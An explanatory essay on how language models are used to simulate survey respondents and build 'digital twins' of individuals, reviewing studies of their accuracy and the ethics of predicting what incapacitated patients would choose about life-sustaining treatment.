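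It may be fairer to compare simulation with a small real survey that is analysed well. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) made this comparison with data on Koreans' use of media such as YouTube and messaging apps, estimating usage in 14 groups defined by age and sex. Partial pooling with 100 real respondents was as accurate as separate group averages from about 400. None of the planned ways of using simulated respondents reliably beat partial pooling.

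Kim then added the simulated figures to the partial-pooling model as another predictor. This improved the estimates for groups with no real respondents, at every sample size with one language model but only at the smallest sizes with another. Kim added this test after the planned ones, so the result needs confirming, but it suggests that the written record is more useful as a starting estimate that real data can correct than as a replacement for real data. This approach still can't help with people the simulation leaves out. Kim's simulated population included nobody under 19, so its teenage group contained only 19-year-olds.

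### From opinions to decisions

A perfectly accurate simulated poll would show, as Pew's real survey did, that 38% of Americans think it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces. But that figure doesn't determine whether a chatbot should defend the practice, criticise it or present both sides.

The same opinions can lead a model to behave differently, depending on how a developer combines them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers, then trained models on the ratings. Training on every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's ratings. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the central problem is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count. Text may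 contain good arguments about that problem, but no amount of text can settle it.

The choice of process also determines which errors in a simulated poll matter. If a developer follows the most popular view, a crude simulation may be good enough. In Prolific's experiment, the method that was worst at reproducing the spread of opinion was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. But a process meant to protect minorities, such as the public vote on Anthropic's constitution, needs the views that simulated respondents tend to leave out. In Pew's January survey, 11% of Americans said that abortion should be illegal in all cases. The simulated figure with Claude Opus 4.6 was zero, so a developer relying on it wouldn't know that this minority existed.

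## Predicting one person's answers: digital twins

Pew combined its digital twins' answers to estimate national opinion, so some of their errors about individuals could cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way when an assistant acts for one person, so it needs a twin that gives that person's answer even when most people would answer differently.

Most twins, like Pew's, involve no additional training. Researchers put the personal data into a language model's prompt, and the model fills the gaps with general information about people from its training data. This resembles partial pooling, except that nobody sets the weight on the personal data, so the model may rely on that data too much or too little.

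### Building a twin

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built twins from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked for people's life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received the whole transcript each time it answered for that person.

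The researchers later checked how much of their test survey the interviews covered. In a typical interview, the participant stated the answer to about one question in ten and said enough to infer the answers to about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what similar people tend to say.

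In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead. A sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in early 2025 on topics including their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Two weeks later they repeated some of the tasks, which showed how consistent their answers were. The researchers published the data as Twin-2K-500, and several later studies have built twins from it.

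### Scoring a twin

The simplest score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Scores like this look better than they are. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a twin that answered at random would average 0.62, and one that always answered 4 would average 0.71, though neither uses any information about the person. When the possible answers have no order, researchers count exact matches, and a twin can do well by always giving the most popular answer.

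That does not raise the correlation across people, which measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. But this correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the answers, so if every twin's answer were exactly two points too high, it would still be 1.

Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person, which is much easier to score well on. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy arguments. A twin that gave the national average for every question could therefore correlate well with almost anyone, even though its answers would be the same for everyone.

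A third approach allows for people's inconsistency by dividing the twin's accuracy by test-retest consistency, which is how often people repeat their own earlier answers. This is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to match answers that change from one week to the next. But dividing by a number below 1 raises every score. If people repeat 80% of their answers to yes-or-no questions, a coin flip has a relative accuracy of 50/80, or about 63%.

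Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone says yes nine times out of ten, at random. They will repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always says yes will be right 90% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 110% (90/82).

### The favourable studies

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The twins matched people's answers 69% of the time, while people matched their own answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 85%, the result that made the study well known. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a relative accuracy of 71%, so most of the 85% didn't depend on the interview.

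The Twin-2K-500 twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy in experiments left out of the prompt, or 88% of people's own consistency when answering the same questions twice. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the first test didn't compare these twins with ones given only demographic details. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experiments' effects.

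In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt their twins with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and included a simpler benchmark. The last column shows each score divided by how consistent people were in their own answers.

| Method | Answers matched | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
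| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer is 75% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. That leaves about 20 percentage points of accuracy that personal data could add. Demographic details added one point, the interview added ten, and the interview and survey answers together added more than thirteen. These gains are better evidence for digital twins than the original 85%, because they separate what the model learned about the person from what would be true of almost anyone.

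Most of the benefit came from a small amount of conversation. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* that a two-hour interview doesn't come close to capturing a whole person, but seems to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes.

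### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues ran a broader test. Between April and June 2025, they invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered topics including privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers preregistered the studies and 164 outcomes. Each person's twin then answered the same questions. Many of the questions were new, so the results were less likely to be in the model's training data.

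| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means missing the person's answer by about 1.5 points on average. The same model missed by 1.6 points when it was given no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between the first two rows could easily be chance, so data that took each participant more than two hours to provide gave no clear improvement over a few facts about their background.

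The personal answers improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Even the model with no personal data had a correlation above zero, because some questions came in several versions and its answers varied with the version.

The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either. Their mean answer differed from the real mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

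### How ranking can improve when accuracy doesn't

In one of the 19 studies, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. Replacing demographic details with the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain the pattern using the example of two people with similar backgrounds who give different ratings.

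| | First person | Second person | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 2 | 4 | – |
| Twin with demographic details | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin with full answers | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The better-informed twins correctly rate the second person as feeling less in control, but their ratings are just as far from the real ones. A charity could use the ranking to find the people who most need help, but the extra information wouldn't help an assistant that needs to know how either person feels.

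If a small survey of the population showed that the full twins' ratings were one point too high on average, subtracting a point would make both exactly right. No single adjustment could make both demographic twins' ratings right, because the two ratings would still be equal. Twins whose ratings correlate well with real answers but are inaccurate may therefore still be useful, if someone collects enough real answers to correct their average.

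### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and found five.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins varied less than real people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model with no personal data than to their own humans |
| Stereotyping | Twins were closer still to twins that had only demographic details |
| Uneven accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance |
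| Slanted views | Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising |
| Too much knowledge and rationality | Twins knew facts their humans didn't, and avoided some common errors of judgement |

The last of these matters for anyone who hopes to use twins to study human mistakes. In one new experiment, a default option influenced people but not their twins. In a well-known older experiment, the twins showed a strong default effect, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of it. A company planning a new pension scheme might therefore get accurate predictions from its employees' twins only if the scheme resembled a published case.

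### Why a good prediction varies less

The low variance in the table's first row is a fault if the goal is to simulate a population, but not necessarily if the goal is to predict each person's answers. Part of any person's answer depends on things the available data don't reveal. The best prediction leaves that part out, so predictions should vary less from person to person than real answers do.

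Suppose the predictions are right on average. Let r be their correlation with the real answers, and let s be their standard deviation as a fraction of the real one. Taking the variance of the real answers as 1, the mean squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs

This is lowest when s = r. The table shows the errors at a correlation of 0.2, close to the average in the mega-study.

| Spread of predictions (s) | Mean squared error |
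|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 (as varied as real people) | 1.60 |

With so little information about individuals, twins whose answers varied as much as real people's would do much worse than a system that gave everyone the average answer. They would do better than the average only if the spread of their answers, as a fraction of the spread of real people's answers, were less than twice the correlation between the two. Partial pooling reduces the spread of estimates for the same reason.

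In a simulated poll, by contrast, the answers must vary as much as real ones. Having the model give a probability for every answer, as in Prolific's experiment, can serve both purposes. The average answer, weighted by those probabilities, gives a prediction, and random draws from them give a set of answers that varies realistically.

The same reasoning weakens some of the evidence for the first two distortions. At a correlation of 0.2, even the best possible predictions would typically be much closer to the average answer than to the person's own. Personal data barely improved the twins' accuracy, which does count against them as predictors.

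### Would better twins do better?

One objection to the mega-study is that it mainly tested one method, in which GPT-4.1 read a long list of questions and answers. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data, and built twins on Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 still did best overall, using a setting that made its answers less random, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752.

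They also tested whether the models or the data were at fault. For each outcome, they trained a conventional prediction program on some people's real answers and had it predict everyone else's from the same personal data. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. No language model could be expected to do much better unless it had knowledge the program lacked, so 500 answers to standard questionnaires may contain little information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question.

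By that standard, the twins' correlation was respectable. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet they ranked people as well as a program trained on about 180 people's answers to them. Their accuracy only matched that of a program trained on about 75 people's answers.

All of those models are now old, and Park and colleagues checked for the same distortions with Claude Opus 5.5 in their revision. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers closed roughly half of the gap between people and twins built from demographic details alone on seven of eight measures. The eighth, excessive rationality, didn't improve. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread of people's answers. The twins also agreed more often with the people they modeled (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about the person (64%), which reverses one of the mega-study's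 findings.

Opus 5.5 with only demographic details barely beat guessing the most common answer, so a better model wasn't enough by itself. The twins built from more data also had an easier test than those in the mega-study. When a twin with survey data answered a General Social Survey question, its prompt could include the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

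### What the twin has to predict

The kind of question asked may explain much of the disagreement between studies. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They gave three freely available language models up to 766 of each person's answers and tested the models' predictions on 183 other answers. The best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the mega-study's. For one model, accuracy was about 0.65 with no personal data, 0.706 with demographic details and 0.762 with all the personal data.

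But the researchers chose the test questions at random from the same questionnaires, and most were about people's circumstances, such as work, housing, income and migration. Only about seven of the 183 covered attitudes, values or personality. Someone's living arrangements are easier to infer from the rest of their record than their opinion of a hiring algorithm is. The study is good evidence that a company could fill gaps in its customer records, but weaker evidence that it could learn what its customers want.

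The twins built with one of the models, Qwen 3, varied almost exactly as much as the real people. Kinzinger and Hartmann count this in its favour, and it is a strength in a simulation. But when used to predict each person's answers, twins with that spread and Qwen 3's average correlation of 0.43 would have a mean squared error about 13% higher than predicting the average answer for everyone.

The format of the data also affected accuracy. A written summary of each person was much shorter than the original questions and answers, but it lost detail. For example, it described someone who had chosen the lowest of six points for how much interruptions annoyed them as someone who doesn't get annoyed. With all the data available, every model was more accurate with the original answers than with the summary. However, Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as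 the full data, perhaps because theirs kept details such as percentile scores.

Twins do best when the personal data closely resemble the new question. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), 301 young smokers each rated ten messages designed to help people stop smoking. Twins given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings predicted the exact score, on a five-point scale, for 45% to 49% of the remaining ratings. That was about 12 percentage points better, on average, than language models without the person's earlier ratings.

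Some of that gain may have come from learning how highly each smoker tends to rate everything. The comparison methods didn't have the seven earlier ratings, so we can't tell from the study whether simply averaging them would have worked as well. Either way, a few answers about the topic in question can be more useful than hundreds about other topics.

### Who the average leaves out

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as those people. It scored these twins separately for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait, because a good average score can hide large errors for unusual people. The twins' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than with no personal text, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did better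 for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the ends, they often gave answers close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

Partial pooling also produces larger errors at the extremes, so such errors don't prove that a method is bad. But if the twins' answers are no better than those of a model given no information about the person, the larger errors for unusual people bring no benefit to anyone.

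The researchers also gave the models people's actual trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 was then the best at turning the scores into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least part of its difficulty was working out someone's personality from their posts. The models tested were old, and newer ones may do this better.

### Replacing participants with their twins

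A researcher who can't recruit enough people might add digital twins to the sample. The safe way is to compare twins with real people for part of the sample, measure the twins' average error, and subtract it from the twins' estimate for everyone else. This keeps the twins' bias out of the result, but it makes the result more precise only if people who give higher answers also tend to have twins that give higher answers.

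Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, calculated how much precision twins could add. Even an unlimited number of twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction r², where r is again their correlation with real answers. Twins can therefore make up for a 10% shortfall in participants only if r is above about 0.316, the square root of 0.1.

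They applied this test to 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data, using the original GPT-4.1-mini twins. Each experiment compared two groups of people, so the relevant correlation was the one within each group. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. In the best case, using the twins would have helped as much as recruiting about 7% more participants. The twins could not have made up for a 10% shortfall in participants in any of the experiments.

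Two of the experiments show how little the average result reveals about the individual predictions.

| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The effects are in standard deviations. The framing experiment described the same choice as a gain to one group and as a loss to the other. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but barely predicted who would answer differently from the rest of their group. The experiment is famous, so the model may have already learned its usual result. In the other experiment, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong, but they predicted differences between individuals better than in any of the other eleven experiments.

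Newer models helped only modestly. Wang and colleagues tested six models on a study of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where knowing a person's party should be useful. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, but fell slightly between two versions of Qwen. Even under favourable assumptions, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

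### Choices with money at stake

In most of these tests, twins predict what people will say. Park and colleagues also had people play five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with someone else. The table gives the average error, with choices in every game scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.39 |
| Twins, with any combination of data | 0.27–0.29 |
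| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Models fine-tuned on the participants' choices | 0.24–0.25 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

People were fairly consistent, so there was something to predict. Yet interviews and surveys didn't make the twins more accurate, and none of them clearly predicted better than the average choice did. The fine-tuned models predicted individual choices with the lowest errors, but they gave nearly everyone the same answer, which makes them poor simulations of a varied population.

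Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when generosity costs them money. If so, a longer interview might not help. They propose adding records of behaviour, such as everyday computer use. These records would raise the same problem as the pension data, where people's behaviour depended on the default as well as on what they wanted.

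## Predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

Researchers can check a digital twin by asking the person it imitates, but doctors sometimes need a prediction because they can't ask the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops at home. Paramedics revive her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She will die if her doctors withdraw tube feeding. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

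S left no advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment someone would want if they became unable to decide. Most people never write one, and even a detailed directive can't cover every situation. Doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to decide for the patient. In the US and other places that highly value individual choice, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement.

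### How often surrogates are right

Researchers use hypothetical cases to test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate's decision was right. They might ask someone to imagine being in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake up. The person says whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

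Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the relatives whom the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates. Surrogates may be less accurate still in real cases, because they have to take in complicated medical facts while frightened or grieving.

Surrogates may also partly report their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

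### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether population-level information could do as well. In opinion surveys, most Americans said that a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, was no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But many wanted life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of a life they would find acceptable.

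The researchers turned these findings into a simple rule. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts refusal. Many scenarios in the earlier studies gave no figures, so for those the researchers had the rule predict acceptance when the description of the patient's prospects was positive and refusal when it was negative.

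They then tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. The rule did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades, even though it predicts the same choice for everyone in the same condition.

Surrogates did about ten points better here than in the 16 studies overall, probably because these scenarios were easier. The researchers had excluded scenarios that didn't involve life-saving treatment, gave too little detail, or ended in a state of health that the surveys hadn't covered. Many of the remaining scenarios were about the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as comas and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

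The selection probably helped the rule too. A rule that predicts the majority's answer for everyone is right as often as people agree with the majority, so it scores 75% if 75% would refuse a treatment and 55% if the public is split 55 to 45. The comparison therefore shows that public opinion can predict a patient's choice as well as a surrogate can when most people agree. It provides much less evidence about harder cases, such as how small a chance of success someone would accept if the likely result was paralysis.

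Equally accurate methods can also make very different mistakes. Suppose 75 of 100 patients in an irreversible coma would refuse treatment and 25 would want it, and surrogates are right 75% of the time about each group.

| | Right about the 75 who would refuse | Right about the 25 who would want treatment | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Surrogates | 56 | 19 | 75 |

The rule is wrong about every patient in the minority, so following it would let 25 people die against their wishes. But it is still useful alongside a surrogate. When the surrogate also predicts refusal, which happens in about 62 of the 100 cases, the chance that the patient would refuse is 90%. In the other 38 cases, it is only 50%. Combining the two sources doesn't lead to more correct decisions in this example, but doctors can see which cases need more time and evidence.

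### From groups to individuals

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed a large survey asking people what treatment they would want in various situations, as well as details such as their age, gender and insurance status. Software would then predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In an example from Shalowitz and colleagues, doctors must decide whether to give antibiotics to a 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, that would be strong evidence that he would too.

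A predictor like this could inform surrogates or, more radically, replace them. People could say in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or the predictor to decide. But members of a group will sometimes disagree, however narrowly the software defines it.

Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient to create what they call a "digital psychological twin". The material could include emails, social media posts, medical records, answers to questions about treatment, or choices in experiments that make people trade one benefit against another. After the patient lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. One variant would start from a model trained on population surveys and adjust it to the individual, much as partial pooling does.

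The twin would also predict how the patient would want others to make the decision. S, for example, might have cared more about her husband and parents agreeing than about which treatment she received. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating the records more often during training.

### What the tests have shown

The first test of a machine-learning predictor came from Switzerland. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data on 1,811 people to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic details, another on data that hospitals would probably have on record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted people's choices more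 accurately than their partners did.

Because the demographic model also beat the partners, a predictor doesn't seem to need detailed personal data to do better than someone close to the patient. The 70.6% accuracy is the best result from any of the models, so it doesn't show how much the personal data added. It is less than 3 points above the usual 68% for surrogates, although the 68% comes from different questions.

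A fairer benchmark would be a system that predicted the same answer for everyone. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which used Swiss data from the same survey programme, found that most people aged 58 or over wanted CPR. If 60% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 60% of the time, and the best model would have improved on that by less than 11 percentage points.

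Even a correctly predicted choice may rest on a mistaken belief. In a national survey, older Swiss adults said whether they would want CPR and estimated how likely a 70-year-old was to survive it and leave hospital. According to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, people who overestimated the chance of survival were more likely to want CPR. Some of them might answer differently if they knew the actual chance.

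In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposal's supporters accept that a predictor should serve a patient's deeper values rather than reproduce every choice the patient would make. They say doctors shouldn't withhold a drip from someone who would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a predictor that correctly disregarded the fear of needles would score lower.

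No alternative test is perfect. People's wishes can change radically when they become ill. Those who recover can say what they think of the decision, but *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that hindsight can affect their answers. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover. That would bring the test closer to the real decision, though the illness or treatment might have changed what someone wants.

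Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the twins built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that 85% accuracy would far exceed that of most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the twins got a smaller share of answers right, and the interviews didn't focus on medical treatment.

### The autonomy objection

Even a highly accurate predictor might be the wrong way to decide. Earp and colleagues attribute a strong version of this objection to the philosopher S. D. John. Here is that version applied to S and a population-based predictor.

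1. People deciding for someone who was once autonomous should respect that autonomy.
2. To respect it, they must use only the reasons, values and evidence that the person used, or would have used, in making such decisions.
3. S would not have decided about tube feeding by finding out what most women of her age and background choose.
4. So a decision that relies on this statistic fails to respect her autonomy, even if it is the one she would have made.

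This objection applies even if the prediction is right, so a bigger survey can't answer it. Similarly, an official who correctly guessed how you would vote and cast your ballot for you would still have taken away your vote.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Doctors can use a statistic as evidence of what S wanted without treating it as a reason for wanting it. They would stop feeding her because she would have refused to be fed, and the survey would be part of how they knew that. Earp and colleagues make a similar point about a grandfather who wouldn't want treatment in a coma if he had less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery. It helps his family to know this even if they never find out why. The premise would also rule out much of what surrogates do, since a husband's guess may depend on what women like his wife usually want, or on what he wants himself.

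The third premise isn't true of everyone. Someone who trusts statistics more than their family could ask in writing for doctors to use a predictor, and doctors would then disrespect that person by ignoring the request. Others might want their family to decide even if the family often guessed wrong. S left no sign of which she would have preferred.

Training a model on S's own words was meant to answer the objection, because her words may express her reasons. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that this isn't enough. As Marchegiani (2026) explains in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Annoni holds that respecting autonomy means following preferences that the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination. Writing a directive is such an act, but making a remark in an email usually isn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* likewise argues that the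 legitimacy of a surrogate decision does not depend mainly on predictive accuracy.

If Annoni is right, relatives can't exercise S's autonomy by guessing either. A surrogate appointed by the patient has authority because the patient chose them, whether or not their guesses are accurate. Annoni's objection is therefore a strong reason to follow any arrangements a patient has made. S made none, so the objection gives her doctors little reason to prefer a relative's guess to a more accurate prediction. They might still have other reasons, such as respect for her family.

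### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani's own objection is aimed at the personalised predictor, and it concerns what such a model can add to the evidence.

1. A patient's digital records either contain relevant evidence of what they would want or they don't.
2. If they do, people can read the evidence directly, so the predictor is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the model must fill the gap with general patterns from its original training, so the predictor is unhelpful as a guide to the patient's own values.
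4. So the predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani counts evidence as relevant only if it directly reflects the patient's beliefs, values or commitments. A demographic fact doesn't count just because it improves a prediction.

She illustrates the argument with Alice, who has brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A predictor might correctly conclude that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the conversation itself, which was recent, private and thoughtful. Fine-tuning removes such details, and a joke can count as much as a considered opinion.

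In another version, Alice's records contain nothing relevant, but the predictor still predicts that she wants to stay on life support. Marchegiani considers this worse than an ordinary population-based prediction, because it looks personal. If the predictor also wrote in Alice's style, her family might take that as evidence that the answer was hers.

In the most realistic version, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. She later told a friend that she had doubts, but kept them from her family for fear of being judged. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often. Giving personal conversations extra weight wouldn't help, because she expressed both views in personal conversations.

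The argument's second premise is weak because evidence can be relevant without being decisive, and someone must then work out what it shows when combined. Suppose that Alice's messages contain ten remarks about independence, illness and risk, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. Her family could learn little from any one remark. But if the remarks were independent and the two choices equally likely beforehand, together they would make the odds of refusal about 58 to 1. Remarks by the same person are never fully independent, so the true odds would be lower. Still, a model that weighed the remarks well would give her family information that they might not get from reading them one by one.

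To weigh such remarks, the model would need information about how they relate to other people's treatment choices. This brings back population-level information, as Marchegiani could object, but so does any interpretation of what someone says. Alice's friend also relies on experience of other people when deciding whether Alice was serious.

Marchegiani accepts that experiments must determine how accurate a predictor can be without direct evidence. She adds that such a predictor would probably have to do significantly better than her alternative to make up for being less transparent.

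### Finding what the patient said

Her alternative, the patient preference retriever, searches the patient's records and shows the family the original words. It splits the records into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model then turns the doctors' question into two opposite statements, one in favour of treatment and one against. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows them with their dates, sources and links to the full conversations.

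For Alice, the results might include an email telling her sister that she wouldn't want to live "hooked up to machines". They might also include a conflicting comment she left on a news story, saying that the worst thing would be to turn off the machines while there was still hope. The family and doctors would decide how much each statement mattered. If the records contained nothing relevant, the retriever might return no results or irrelevant ones, but it wouldn't generate a wish she had never expressed.

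This is a clear improvement when a patient has said something specific, but the retriever may still rely on population-level information. Marchegiani's example also lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that Alice may have wanted treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have. Neither mentions life support. Sorting them this way depends on assumptions about what religious people and organ donors tend to want, and the layout could make those assumptions look like facts about Alice.

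The search could also miss passages or put them on the wrong side, because such software often represents a statement and its opposite with similar numbers. The retriever also leaves the final inference to surrogates, who are often wrong. Discussing a patient's wishes in advance didn't make surrogates more accurate in the earlier studies, so showing them old messages may not help either. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the passages, others a prediction, and a third group both. The retriever would also expose more of the patient's private life than a predictor would.

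Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that gives its reasons. For example, it might cite an email in which the patient wrote that he was sad the recipient's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. A fine-tuned model might get the email wrong or invent it. But a system that retrieved such passages before giving a probability, and showed the family both, would let them check the evidence and still help them weigh it.

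### What surrogates say and what they might do

Surrogates often report considerable anxiety and distress about being responsible for such decisions. A prediction might make them feel less alone with the choice, but some critics worry that it would add pressure, because relatives who disagreed with it would feel they had to prove it wrong. S's husband and parents might accept a prediction as a way to settle their dispute, or the side it favoured might use it against the other.

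Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify their views to doctors, and could choose not to see the prediction. They also think disagreeing with the predictor could help relatives notice when grief or money worries were influencing them. There is still little evidence of what surrogates would want. Shalowitz and colleagues noted in 2007 that the few direct studies didn't show whether making these decisions was good or bad for families overall, and Earp and colleagues have yet to publish their findings on how accurate a predictor would need to be for patients and relatives.

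In a German study that Earp and colleagues cite, anaesthesiologists and specialists in internal medicine were generally hesitant about tools that predict patients' choices. They worried about unexplained answers and a loss of individuality in care, though they expected the tools to add some objectivity and save some time.

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. They blame the predictors' design more than ethical objections or poor accuracy. Most proposals would produce a few general preferences, like an automated advance directive, and apply them in every setting. But after a severe brain injury, the patient's outlook can change while the family and doctors are still deciding, so a fixed answer may be of little use.

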